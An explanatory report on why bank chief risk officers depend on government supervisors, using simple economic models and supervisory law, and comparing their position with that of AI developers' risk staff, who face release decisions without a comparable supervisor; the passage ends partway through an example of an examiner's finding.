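# How bank chief risk officers depend on outside supervisors, and what AI developers lack

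## Risk officers, bank supervisors and AI developers

A chief risk officer (CRO) is the executive who measures and limits the risks that a bank takes. The CRO should be independent of the units that take those risks, which means being able to object, report to the board of directors, and keep their job, pay and staff when an objection costs the bank money. Banks also answer to government supervisors, who can read their internal records and demand changes. One explanation of why risk officers have influence is that these supervisors back them. This explanation now matters for AI too, because companies that train the most capable models have people doing a similar job without a comparable supervisor.

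Suppose the head of commercial property lending at a large bank wants to double the loan book. The loans pay well, the borrowers are up to date on their payments and rival banks are growing faster. The chief risk officer (CRO) says no, because too much of the bank would then depend on property prices. The lending head can show the chief executive this year's profit, while the CRO can only point to a loss that may never come. If the bank holds back and prices do fall, nobody sees the losses it avoided. "You're always proving a negative," said Eugene Ludwig, a former head of the agency that supervises US national banks, in American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (November 2007).

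The chief executive may listen because the CRO is persuasive or has influence with the directors. Another possible reason is that the chief executive expects a government examiner to review the same loan files later and ask why the bank overrode its own risk function.

### What a risk officer does, and for whom

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators, divides risk management into "three lines of defence" in its *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026). Business units take risks and answer for them. A separate risk function, led by the chief risk officer (CRO), monitors and challenges the business units, and internal audit checks both. The CRO helps the board decide how much risk the bank will accept, turns that decision into limits, and reports when a unit breaches one. The CRO should not run any business that earns revenue or hold another role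 such as finance chief.

Under the guidelines, the CRO should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet them without executive directors present. The directors approve the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. A bank that removes its CRO should announce the removal and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Each country's authorities apply these guidelines as they see fit.

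Practice is looser. In the survey of US banks used in Stewart's *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer?* (2026), 81% of respondents said the CRO reported directly to the chief executive. In Deloitte's *Global risk management survey, 12th edition*, which covered 57 financial institutions around the world in 2020, 70% said the same and 53% named the board, so some CROs evidently report to both. Deloitte thought 70% was low and listed it among signs that CROs lack authority. That is reasonable if reporting to the chief executive marks seniority, but the chief executive is also the person whom the CRO in the property dispute has to contradict. Only 63% of the institutions in Deloitte's survey said that their directors held executive sessions with the CRO.

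Most risk officers don't settle disputes by veto. Eric Holmquist, a consultant and former bank CRO, told Banking Dive that the officer "should lead by influence, not by authority". Some banks give the CRO a veto over individual loans. But according to the 2007 account in American Banker, an officer can do little to control risk without the chief executive's explicit support. Kevin Blakely, who had been CRO at KeyCorp, described officers whom the chief executive "overruled or undercut". CROs therefore spend much of their working day persuading people. They told the consultancy McKinsey that they spend up to 56% of their time with the executive team and the board, the ABA Banking Journal reported in 2025. In the same work, McKinsey listed treating supervisors as partners among the habits of leading CROs.

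### How the post spread

The role of chief risk officer (CRO) grew out of narrower jobs. American Banker's *How crisis transformed the bank chief risk officer* traces it to the 1970s and 1980s, when US policymakers loosened the limits on deposit rates and banks hired managers to watch the gap between what they paid savers and what they earned on loans. Mortgage and fee businesses brought further risks in the 1990s. Susan Bies, later a governor of the Federal Reserve, became the first CRO of First Tennessee in 1995, but the managers of credit and interest-rate risk reported to someone else.

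According to a 2007 count in American Banker, only five of the 25 largest US commercial banking companies had an executive with firm-wide risk duties around 1997. Seven had one around 2002, and 19 did by the end of 2006. Most of the largest US banks therefore had a CRO before the financial crisis and before the law required one. But regulators had "pushed and prodded" banks for at least a decade to pull their risk management together, J.H. Caldwell of Deloitte said at the time. None of the five big investment banks, which the securities regulator oversaw as groups, named an executive-level CRO in its filings in early 2007. This suggests that bank regulators may have made a difference, but Caldwell also blamed "a trader's mentality" at the investment banks, so the comparison can't show how much was due to regulators.

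Having a chief risk officer (CRO) did not prevent banks' losses in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. The Financial Stability Board (2013), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, concluded that the crisis had exposed weaknesses in boards, in firm-wide risk management and in the independent checks on both. Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, is more critical of the officers themselves. Many banks appointed CROs around the turn of the century, when regulators brought in new policies on risk, and the banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives then soared. Dobbin suggests that CROs encouraged this because they had come to maximize risk-adjusted returns, and the derivatives looked good on that measure. If so, a supervisor's backing would have been of little use to these officers, because they saw nothing to object to.

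After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led to requirements for a board risk committee at publicly traded US bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets and a designated CRO at those with at least $50 billion. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* describes these original thresholds. Smaller firms appointed CROs too. A survey cited in American Banker's *Don't Bank Too Much on the Chief Risk Officer* found CROs at 71% of publicly traded banks and thrifts, up from 40% three years earlier. The article attributed the increase to regulators and governance watchdogs who treated a missing CRO as a red flag.

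Deloitte's surveys, which cover other financial firms as well as banks, show a steadier rise in the share with a CRO or equivalent. National Law Review's *Financial Institutions Further Embracing Enterprise Risk Management* puts it at 65% in 2002 and 73% in 2008. Business Insurance's *Credit risk top concern of financial services risk managers* reports 86% in 2010, 95% in 2018 and every respondent in 2020. The samples changed between rounds (131 institutions in 2010, 57 in 2020), so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

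By 2016, all ten of the largest US banks also had a dedicated board risk committee, compared with 20% in 2008 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Board Governance*, 2016). According to that analysis, regulation was not the only cause, and the banks went further than the rules required, for instance by putting more independent directors on the committees.

Supervisors may well lead smaller banks to appoint a CRO even without a legal mandate. Stewart reports that 54% of the surveyed US banks have a CRO, but that 96% of those with $5 billion to $10 billion in assets do, though they are far below the size at which the law requires one. A recruiter told her that banks start to consider appointing a CRO near $1 billion in assets, because regulatory scrutiny increases at that size. However, larger banks are also more complicated and might want a CRO anyway.

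### What a supervisor adds to written rules

Prudential supervision is continuing government oversight of whether a bank is run safely. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* reduces it to the power to gather information from inside the firm and discretion over how to act on that information.

Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, gives the clearest account of why rules alone fall short in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* Nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure the way an environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney, so a rule capping that risk at 1% would be unenforceable. Regulators instead write rules about things they can observe, such as how much of a bank's funding comes from its owners (its capital), and banks adjust to the rules. For example, the first international capital rules required no capital against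 promises to lend that ran for up to a year, but did require it for longer ones. Banks responded by making many promises that ran for just under a year, which complied with the rule but left them carrying more risk than its drafters had assumed.

A supervisor with access to the bank can notice such things. In the property dispute, an outside investor sees only a total for commercial property loans, but an examiner can check how carefully the bank valued the buildings and verified the borrowers' income. These inspections, called examinations, cover records, staff and controls, and end in findings and ratings that mostly stay confidential. In the US, a formal finding that the bank must correct is called a "matter requiring attention" (MRA). Tarullo notes that most of what supervisors tell banks is not legally binding, but banks usually act on it. Supervisors can back this advice with orders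 against "unsafe or unsound" practices, fines and bans on individuals, or by holding up a merger.

Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the insured state-chartered banks that have not joined. In the United Kingdom, the main supervisor is the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England. In the euro area, the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks directly and leaves most day-to-day supervision of the others to national authorities.

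US risk officers can now expect less backing from these agencies. In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC finalized standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit how far back they may look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The change makes it harder for examiners to issue formal criticism and leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing risk, according to Sanneh (2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*). The OCC (2025) had already proposed raising the asset threshold for its risk-governance standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. Supervisors can also fail when their powers have not been reduced. Three sizeable US banks collapsed in spring 2023 after years of supervisory shortcomings under both parties' appointees, and Tarullo doubts that the present system can do its job reliably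 even when its leaders want it to.

### Why governments stand behind banks at all

Four terms explain why the public has an interest in a bank's risks. A bank might fund $100 million in loans with $8 million from its owners and $92 million from depositors.

A capital requirement sets the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners, who bear losses first. If $5 million of the loans go bad, the owners lose $5 million and the depositors lose nothing. If $12 million go bad, the owners lose their entire $8 million and someone else bears the remaining $4 million. The requirement also gives the CRO a figure to cite in arguments, because doubling the bank's property lending would require more of the owners' money.

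Deposit insurance is a public guarantee that depositors get their money back, up to a limit, if their bank fails. The standard limit in the United States is $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so a saver with $50,000 in a failed bank loses nothing.

That saver has little reason to ask what the bank does with the money. The bank can lend heavily on property without paying savers more for the added risk, and the insurance fund covers part of the loss if the loans fail. This is moral hazard, the incentive to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss.

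An externality is harm that falls on people outside a firm, so the firm doesn't count it when making decisions. A failing bank that sells bonds quickly drives down their price, and other firms that hold the same bonds may have to record losses. Fear also spreads between banks. Tarullo describes how the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 put similar banks under stress, and two of them failed.

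Moral hazard and externalities can each make a risk worth taking for a bank's owners but not for the public. A risk officer who represents only the owners would allow such a risk.

### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the dependence claim is that a CRO without a supervisor has no real authority and is only an adviser whom the chief executive can ignore. A few well-documented cases of CROs stopping profitable activities at unsupervised firms would refute it. Boards can at least try to give the officer authority themselves. James Lam, who chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, told Banking Dive that he had sought a written rule that the chief executive could not hire or fire the CRO, or change the officer's pay, without the committee's approval. That rule did not involve a supervisor, although E*Trade Bank was itself supervised.

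The weak form is that a supervisor makes it riskier for the chief executive to ignore the CRO, though the CRO may have other sources of influence and may still lose. Holmquist's recollections fit this version. As a CRO, he would tell managers that a plan did not match the bank's strategy or its appetite for risk, and that it would have "a regulatory trigger". The managers tended to reply that they had been thinking much the same. The supervisor's likely reaction was one of several arguments he gave, as the weak form predicts, but the anecdote cannot show whether the others would have been enough. Finding out would require comparing banks, or periods, with more and less supervision.

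An AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework is its published account of how it assesses severe risks, such as help with building weapons, and what it will do about them. Somebody at the company has to judge those risks and advise on a release or block it. This AI risk officer, whatever their title, can end up in the same position as the CRO in the property dispute. A product head wants to launch, the revenue is visible, and the harm is uncertain and would fall largely on outsiders. Wills argues that supervision suits AI because the technology changes too fast for fixed rules and the companies know more about it than governments do, but concedes that supervisors may defer too much to an industry that can pay far higher salaries. The AI risk officer has less outside backing than a bank's CRO. The largest US banks have dedicated teams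 of government supervisors who monitor them year-round, and AI developers have none. AI developers also have no capital requirement to make a risky launch more expensive, and no deposit insurer with its own money at stake.

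## Theory: why a risk officer may need backing from outside the firm

When a risk officer objects to a risk that is good for the firm's owners but bad for the public, they are asking their employer to give up money. Two examples with invented figures, one for a bank and one for an AI developer, illustrate how much money that can be and what would change the owners' minds.

### A bank that gains from the worse plan

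Suppose a bank holds assets that cost 100. Insured depositors put up 95 and the owners put up 5, and deposits pay no interest. The CRO favors a safe plan, under which the assets return 102. The head of lending favors a risky plan, under which they return either 112 or 84 with equal chance.

| | Assets return | Depositors receive | Owners keep | Deposit insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 102 | 95 | 7 | 0 |
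| Risky plan, if it works | 112 | 95 | 17 | 0 |
| Risky plan, if it fails | 84 | 95 | 0 | 11 |
| Risky plan, on average | 98 | 95 | 8.5 | 5.5 |

The risky plan returns 98 on average, which is less than the assets cost and 4 less than the safe plan returns. The owners still prefer it, because they expect 8.5 from it and only 7 from the safe plan. They keep the whole gain if it works, but if it fails and the bank loses 16, they lose only their 5 and the insurer pays the other 11. Listening to the CRO therefore costs the owners 1.5 on average and saves the insurer 5.5.

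In this example, a board that looks after the owners has little reason to give the CRO much power, even though nobody is reckless or misinformed.

A capital requirement can change that. Suppose the owners put up E and the depositors put up 100 − E. The safe plan leaves the owners with 2 + E. The risky plan leaves them with 12 + E half the time and, as long as E is below 16, nothing the other half, for an average of 6 + E/2. The safe plan is better for them once E is above 8. With equity of 10, they expect 12 from the safe plan and 11 from the risky one, so they now gain by following the CRO's advice.

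But the amount of equity needed depends on the gamble. Suppose the head of lending finds another plan that returns 120 or 76. The average is still 98, but the owners now need more than 16 of equity before they prefer the safe plan. A requirement of 10 would stop the first gamble but not the second, so someone has to notice if the bank switches.

A penalty also works if it costs the owners more than 1.5 on average. If examiners detect the risky plan half the time and the owners pay the fine out of their own pockets, it has to be above 3. If the bank pays, the fine has to be above 6, because the owners feel it only when the gamble succeeds. When the gamble fails, they have lost everything anyway, so a fine imposed after the failure doesn't deter them. Supervisors therefore have to threaten the fine while the bank still looks healthy, which is also when the CRO is losing the argument.

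The insurer could instead charge for the risk. If it recognized the risky plan in advance and charged the owners 5.5 to cover it, that plan would leave them with 3, and they would choose the safe one. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) points out that economists who study bank capital rules often assume the insurer does not price risk this way. US banks with poor examination ratings do pay higher premiums, according to Tarullo. But those premiums depend on an examiner having looked inside the bank.

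### An AI developer without insured depositors

An AI developer can face a similar temptation even without a public insurer. Suppose that releasing a model now earns 10, while waiting for more safety tests earns 7 because some customers go to rivals in the meantime. Early release carries a 1% chance of causing harm of 1,000 to outsiders, a risk that waiting removes. If the harm occurs, the courts can make the developer pay 100 of the 1,000.

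The developer's expected payment is 1% of 100, or 1, so early release nets it 9. The expected harm to everyone is 1% of 1,000, or 10, so early release nets society 0. Waiting is worth 7 to both. An AI risk officer who argues for waiting asks the developer to give up 2 so that society gains 7.

The developer prefers to wait only if its expected payment is above 3, which means it must stand to pay more than 300 of the harm. Whether a capital rule helps depends on why the developer would now pay only 100.

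The AI developer may have no more than 100 to pay with. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes this situation, in which a court finds someone liable for more than they own. In the 2005 version of the model, a person who takes up a risky activity bears the cost of taking care plus p × min(y, h), where p is the chance of an accident, y is the person's assets and h is the harm. Someone whose assets are smaller than the harm takes up the activity too often and takes too little care. If the AI developer has so little, a rule that makes it hold more than 300 would lead it to wait.

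If the law instead lets victims recover only 100, the developer could hold 1,000 in reserve and still expect to pay 1, so the capital rule would do nothing. When a bank's loans go bad, by contrast, the loss comes out of the owners' equity without anyone having to sue. An AI developer's owners lose money from harm to outsiders only if somebody can make the company pay.

That is far from certain. Responsibility may be split among the company that made the model, a cloud provider, the business that customized it and the user who gave it a task (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). It is even harder to assign when the model is open-source. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability for catastrophic AI harm, says that developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to the businesses that build on their models. An EU directive due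 to apply from December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective AI products, according to Axios. But people who win a claim may still be unable to collect. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that developers underinvest in safety partly because they could not pay for a catastrophe. If so, what developers can be held liable for and what they can pay are both limited, and raising only one of these limits would achieve little.

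Even where the harm could be paid for, asset requirements in Shavell's model do not make the people who meet them any more careful. They work by keeping out people with few assets, including some whose activity would have been worthwhile, so the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) instead assumes that people can control the size of the harm rather than its likelihood, and finds that it may then be best to ban those who could not pay for it. An AI developer has some control over both, since more testing might make an accident less likely and a release to fewer users might make it smaller.

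### Disagreement about the odds

So far everyone has agreed that the chance of harm is 1%. In a real dispute, the product head and the AI risk officer would probably disagree about that number. If management thinks the chance is 0.2%, the developer would prefer to wait only if its bill exceeded 1,500, which is more than the harm itself. If management's estimate is below 0.3%, even liability for the full harm would not change the developer's decision.

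*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents a general model of this problem. A developer decides whether to release an AI system to everyone, try it on a limited group first or withhold it. Without intervention, the developer considers only the share of the harm to society that it bears itself. If it must pay for all the harm that occurs, it makes the right decision as long as it and society agree about the risk. If it is more optimistic than society, it expects to pay less and releases too much. A cap on what it pays weakens the deterrent further. In the model, a regulator who can require a limited trial and then approve or refuse the full release does better, because the result does not depend on what the developer believes.

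The assumption of optimism may not fit every company. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting "serious, or potentially serious" problems with cybersecurity and biology, though he also thinks the way to deal with them is to release products and learn. But there is still trouble if the people who decide on a release are merely more optimistic than the people who would suffer the harm. Chen and Hua, in *The Economic Journal*, also conclude that extreme AI risks make full liability impractical and that regulation limiting those risks can do better.

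### Why rules need someone on the inside

The bank that switched to a wider gamble was still complying with its capital requirement. Tarullo bases his argument for supervision on this kind of problem. Legislators and regulators decide how much risk of bank failure to accept in exchange for more lending, and they write rules meant to keep risk at that level. He argues that supervisors should stop banks from taking more risk than that while complying on paper.

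His first reason is that nobody can observe a bank's risk of failure. A capital rule therefore has to assume how risky each type of asset is, based mostly on past losses and on the premise that banks lend competently. A bank that doesn't check its borrowers' income isn't lending competently, but it may still comply with the rule. Banks also keep finding new gaps in the rules. After the 2008 crisis, regulators began to require capital for short committed credit lines too, but Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer more "uncommitted" lines, with an informal assurance that they will honor them. Banks do not formally report these lines, so a regulator can find them only by looking inside the bank.

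This reason seems to apply even more strongly to AI. Bank regulators have decades of data on loan losses, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the 1% in the example. An AI rule would have to rely on substitutes such as test results or the computing power used in training, and developers could adapt to those as banks did to the rules on credit lines.

Tarullo's next reason is that outsiders cannot see into a bank's balance sheet. Badly made loans can also perform well for years, until property prices fall or a recession starts. This applies only partly to AI. Anyone can put questions to a released model, so outsiders can find many faults themselves. But they cannot do this before the release, when the AI risk officer has to object. They also don't see unpublished test results or the advice that management rejected. And a fault that causes harm only in rare circumstances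 may stay hidden for as long as a bad loan.

Finally, risk can grow quickly in a bank because all its products use money, which it can move into property lending as soon as it sees a profit there. A factory needs time to retool. An AI developer can be even faster than a bank, since it can offer a new system to all its users at once. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, harm grows with the number of users, and a limited trial is useful because the developer can still withdraw the system afterwards. A developer can do this if the system runs on its own computers, but not if people have already downloaded it. If a release is irreversible, the regulator in their model has to allow or forbid it at the outset.

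One part of Tarullo's argument doesn't carry over to AI. Bank supervisors now have a large body of rules to protect, with capital requirements at the center. The first binding US capital regulation dates only from 1985. In the 1960s, supervisors had few such rules and in effect decided for themselves, bank by bank, how much risk was acceptable. A supervisor of AI developers would start from a similar position, so a developer's risk officer who warned that the supervisor would object could cite only the supervisor's judgment, not a rule like a minimum capital ratio.

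### When an independent risk manager fails anyway

In the bank example, the owners wanted the gamble. A firm can also take gambles its owners don't want, if its traders gain from risks that lose the firm money. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar's *Financial Risk Management* (2009) models when an independent risk manager can prevent this.

A trader chooses between two assets of equal average value. One is riskier, paying more if it succeeds and losing more if it fails. Before she chooses, she and the risk manager both see a signal of which asset is more likely to succeed. After she chooses, the manager learns how much it would cost to tie up the firm's capital, then approves or rejects the purchase. The trader gets a bigger bonus if the riskier asset succeeds and nothing if her choice fails, so she is tempted to pick the riskier asset even when the signal favors the safer one.

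She follows a signal in favor of the safer asset if

q × F(q × h₂) × g₂ > (1 − q) × F((1 − q) × h₁) × g₁

where q is the chance that the signal is right. The trader's rewards if the riskier and the safer asset succeed are g₁ and g₂, and the manager's are h₁ and h₂. F(x) is the chance that capital costs less than x, in which case the manager approves. Each side of the condition multiplies the chance of success by the chance of approval and the reward.

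Suppose the signal is right 60% of the time. Without a risk manager, the trader picks the riskier asset if its bonus is more than 1.5 times the other one. Now add a manager who gets a reward of 1 for a success with either asset, and let F(x) equal x. He approves the safer asset 60% of the time and the riskier one 40% of the time. The trader's chance of a bonus is then 36% with the safer asset and 16% with the riskier one, so she picks the riskier asset only if its bonus is more than 2.25 times the other. When the bonus is between 1.5 and 2.25 times as large, the manager changes her choice without rejecting anything, because she expects his objection and avoids it. A bank's managers might likewise drop a plan they expect an examiner to criticize.

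The manager's influence can disappear in several ways:

- **The trader's bonus becomes too steep.** If the larger bonus is three times the smaller, she gambles even though he will probably refuse.
- **The manager shares in the upside.** If he gets 1.5 when the riskier asset succeeds, he approves both assets equally often. The trader then gambles at the same 1.5 threshold as if he were not there.
- **The assets become riskier.** A larger possible gain tempts the trader more, even if the manager's own pay is flat.
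- **The trader can reward the manager for approving.** She might offer him a better-paid job on the trading side. With bonuses of 2.2 and 1 she would normally follow the signal, but a promise worth 0.24 raises his chance of approving the riskier asset from 40% to 64%, and the gamble becomes worthwhile.

Landier and colleagues also describe a remedy that needs no regulator, in which the firm charges a trader more for capital when a purchase goes against the available information. If the charge is high enough, the trader always follows that information. The Swiss bank UBS did not do this before the financial crisis. By its own account, it passed its cheap funding on to its business units without adjusting for how they used it. The remedy is weaker when the information is poor, or when the firm bases the charge on market prices that understate risk.

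This counts against the strong form of the dependence claim, that a CRO has no real authority without a supervisor. In the model, the power to refuse transactions and the right pay are enough to give a risk manager authority. But most CROs can't refuse a transaction outright. The model also assumes that the firm wants the better asset. Owners who prefer the gamble, like those in the bank example, could give traders steep bonuses and the risk manager a share of the upside. Internal independence can protect owners from risks their staff take, but it does much less to protect the public when the owners themselves want the risk.

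### When rivals make caution expensive

Competition can weaken firms' risk management. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2019) models firms that compete for short-lived trading opportunities. Before trading, each firm decides whether to check that the trade suits its existing risks. Checking avoids bad trades but takes time, during which a rival may take the opportunity. Firms that skip the check trade faster, which puts more time pressure on the others and leads them to skip it too. All of them can end up worse off than if everyone had kept checking. When time pressure is extreme, firms check in slumps but not in booms, however valuable the information would be.

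Capital requirements do not solve this problem in the model, because each firm would still ignore the pressure it puts on its rivals. Bouvard and Lee instead favor mandatory standards for risk management. Such standards would help a CRO directly, since the head of trading could no longer argue that rivals skip the check.

AI releases plausibly have the same features: safety tests take time, rivals may launch first and demand is strong. In the earlier example, waiting earned the developer only 7 because customers left for rivals. Suppose each developer would earn 9.5 if all of them had to wait. Each nets only 9 by releasing early, so a common rule would leave them all better off. An AI risk officer can't impose such a rule, because the officer can delay only one company.

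### What could support a risk officer without a supervisor

Owners with long horizons have more to lose than this year's equity. Suppose the bank's future business is worth V to its owners and disappears if the bank fails. The safe plan is then worth 7 + V to them and the risky plan 8.5 + V/2, so they prefer the safe plan if V is above 3, even without any rule or penalty. Similarly, the AI developer prefers to wait if the harm would also destroy future business worth more than 200, even though the courts can take only 100.

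For a successful AI developer, 200 may not be a high figure, since it is only 20 times what the early release earns. This is probably the best reason to expect an AI risk officer to have some influence without outside backing. But it assumes that customers and investors would blame the developer and abandon it, and that caution leaves the future business intact. If waiting would put the developer behind for good, looking further ahead gives it more reason to release early. Economists have studied a related effect in banking, where competition can reduce the value of a bank's future business and so give its owners less reason to be cautious.

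Uninsured creditors could also support the CRO. If they knew about the bank's risky plan, they would demand 106 when it succeeds, to make up for getting only 84 when it fails. The owners would then expect only 3 from the risky plan, so they would choose the safe one. But this works only if the creditors see the plan before they lend and can stop the bank from changing it. If they lend on the safe plan's terms and the owners then switch to the risky plan, the owners again expect 8.5.

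Depositors seldom look that closely. Tarullo draws on the economist Gary Gorton's argument that people who hold money-like claims pay little attention until something alarms them, and then run. At Silicon Valley Bank, large uninsured depositors apparently stayed mostly unconcerned until the bank admitted that it needed capital. Tarullo adds that holders of long-term bank debt have more reason to investigate but can't get some of the information they need. An AI developer's creditors would help even less, because they care about losses that reach the company, and in the example 900 of the 1,000 in harm never reaches it.

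Developers sometimes hold back without being ordered to. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only restricted access to its AI system Claude Mythos, under Project Glasswing, to learn about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues report that when they first presented their model, people often found it implausible that a company would do this. The model predicts such trials if the developer would itself suffer enough of the harm. But it also predicts that the developer will include more users in the trial than would be best for society and will later release some systems it should have withdrawn, so Glasswing does not show that developers restrain themselves enough without a supervisor.

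### Why supervisors fail too

A supervisor helps the CRO only if the bank expects the supervisor to act. Tarullo thinks supervision usually contributes to safety. He attributes its periodic failures, under administrations of both parties, to the conditions in which supervisors work.

Supervisors face political pressure to be lenient in good times. Borrowers want credit, insured depositors feel safe, and hardly anyone campaigns for less lending. In January 2006, the US banking agencies proposed guidance to rein in commercial property loans, the kind at issue in the CRO's dispute. Members of Congress from both parties complained at a hearing that the guidance would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many after substantial losses on such loans.

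The largest banks have also grown much faster than the staff who examine them. The five largest US bank holding companies had combined assets of about $2.3 trillion in 1999 and $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than a threefold increase after inflation. The number of OCC examiners grew by about 27% over the same period. The banks' business has also become harder to understand, and Tarullo doubts that the average supervisor at a large bank has the expertise to find hidden risks.

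Excessive supervision is much easier to see than lax supervision. A bank notices when a supervisor asks for too much, and it can complain to the agency's leaders or to Congress. If a supervisor misses a flaw in the bank's risk model, the public usually finds out only after the losses. Agency leaders can therefore relax supervision without changing any published rule, and outsiders have trouble telling how much protection they have lost.

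Tarullo is less convinced that supervisors go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them, since a bank might prefer to hire someone rigorous. He thinks careers inside the agency matter more. Leaders who want strict supervision issue lists of priorities, and staff protect themselves by working through the list. A supervisor who pursues some other risk may neglect a listed one or have a proposed action rejected. Supervisors have told him that a bank failure is a remote possibility, whereas the penalty for departing from their leaders' priorities is immediate. As a result, even leaders committed to strict supervision can discourage staff from looking for unexpected problems that written rules miss.

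This puts the supervisor in much the same position as the CRO. Both warn about losses that may never come, and both depend on superiors who may not back them. Tarullo notes that a bank may start to resist or ignore its supervisors if it learns they have lost standing in their own agency. In the bank example, the expected penalty then falls below 1.5 and the owners prefer the gamble again. This is most likely to happen in a boom, when the head of lending's case already looks strongest.

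A change in the law may make such lapses more frequent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in Trump v. Slaughter that Congress could not protect the heads of the Federal Trade Commission from removal by the president without cause. Tarullo thinks the reasoning will quite likely extend to the OCC and the FDIC, though perhaps not to the Federal Reserve. Agency heads whom the president can fire at will have more reason to share an elected politician's preference for growth now over stability later.

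Tarullo still would not abolish supervision and rely on rules alone. Without inspections, capital and liquidity requirements would have to be much higher, and he expects this would cut lending sharply, push it towards less regulated firms, or both.

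## Legal texts: what supervisors can do for and to a risk officer

A chief executive has reason to worry about a supervisor's reaction only if the supervisor can act on it. Three supervisory powers matter to a CRO: approving who gets the job, examining the bank, and penalizing the bank or the people who run it. The approval power varies a lot between countries, and US agencies have recently narrowed their use of the other two.

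### Approval: who can become CRO

UK supervisors have a direct say in who serves as a bank's chief risk officer. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a bank needs a regulator's approval before anyone takes up a designated senior management job. The rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) makes the chief risk function one of those jobs and defines it as having overall responsibility for the bank's risk controls and reporting directly to the board on them. The bank applies on the candidate's behalf and states what the candidate will be responsible for. The PRA can approve only someone it considers fit and proper, and it needs the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat their customers. The PRA can attach conditions to its approval and can later withdraw it.

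The bank can dismiss a CRO without the PRA's permission, but it has to notify the regulators, and the next CRO has to pass the same test. A chief executive who fires the CRO for opposing the property loans therefore can't be sure of getting someone more agreeable. Larger banks must also make a named senior manager, usually a non-executive director, responsible for safeguarding the independence of the risk function. If the chief executive forces the CRO out, the PRA can ask that manager why they let it happen.

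EU law used to rely mainly on the bank's own board. Article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires the head of risk to be an independent senior manager with direct access to the directors who oversee management. The bank can't remove the head of risk without those directors' prior approval. Supervisors vet all members of the management board, but whether they also vetted a head of risk who wasn't on it depended on national law.

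Member states had to apply amendments to this directive from January 11, 2026. Supervisors must now assess whether large banks' finance chiefs and heads of risk, compliance and internal audit are suitable. If they find a head of risk unsuitable, they can make the bank keep that person out of the job. A bank that wants to remove its head of risk still needs only its directors' approval.

The Basel guidelines go a little further on removal by expecting the bank to discuss its reasons with the supervisor. This does not give the supervisor a veto, but a supervisor who hears that the CRO left after a dispute about property lending knows which loans to look at next.

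US agencies do not normally approve a healthy bank's CRO. Under Section 32 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, a bank that falls short of its capital requirements or is in "troubled condition" must give its agency notice, normally 30 days, before it hires a senior executive, and the agency can block the hire. A bank is usually in troubled condition if it has one of the two worst ratings on a five-point scale or is under a formal order to improve its finances. An agency that issues an enforcement order can also require the bank to hire qualified officers and to get the agency's approval for them. By the time an agency can use these powers, the bank has probably already taken the risks that a good CRO would have opposed.

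None of these texts lets a supervisor stop a healthy bank from dismissing its CRO. The explicit protection against dismissal comes from the board. Supervisory approval may still help a CRO stand firm, because a UK risk officer who gives in too easily could have trouble getting the PRA's approval for the next job.

### Examination: what supervisors can see and ask

Federal law lets an examiner look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. An examiner who reviews the property loans can ask the CRO whether anyone objected to them and what happened next. The CRO can answer without going behind the chief executive's back. A chief executive who knows that examiners meet the CRO has to assume they may hear about any objection management overruled.

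The OCC's 2014 risk-governance guidelines for large banks make such objections harder to suppress. Under the guidelines, the risk function should tell the board or its risk committee when it disagrees with the chief executive about a material risk. The bank should also have a procedure for telling the board and the OCC when a business unit breaches a risk limit. The board or its risk committee approves the CRO's appointment, removal and pay.

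Supervisors normally give US banks a full examination every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is small and in good condition. As many as 188 more community banks may now qualify for the longer cycle under a change that Congress required in a housing bill (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*). Supervisors monitor the largest banks year-round and typically examine them several times a year.

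Examinations lead to ratings and findings. The main US rating system for banks, CAMELS, scores capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bad rating stays confidential, but matters because of what the agencies can then do to the bank.

Larger banks have far more findings. At the end of 2025, the eight largest and most complex US banking groups had 121 findings outstanding with the Federal Reserve, or about 15 each, according to its *Supervisory Developments*. More than 3,300 community banking organizations had 1,007 between them, or about three for every ten organizations. These totals include MRAs and the more urgent "matters requiring immediate attention". A CRO at a very large bank can usually cite an open finding when arguing with management, but many small banks have none.

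### From an examiner's finding to a changed practice

Suppose Federal Reserve examiners sample the bank's commercial property loans and find that its loan officers rely on old valuations and never test what would happen if rents fell. The portfolio is so large that a plausible drop in property prices would end the bank's status as "well capitalized", the regulatory category for banks that comfortably meet their capital requirements.

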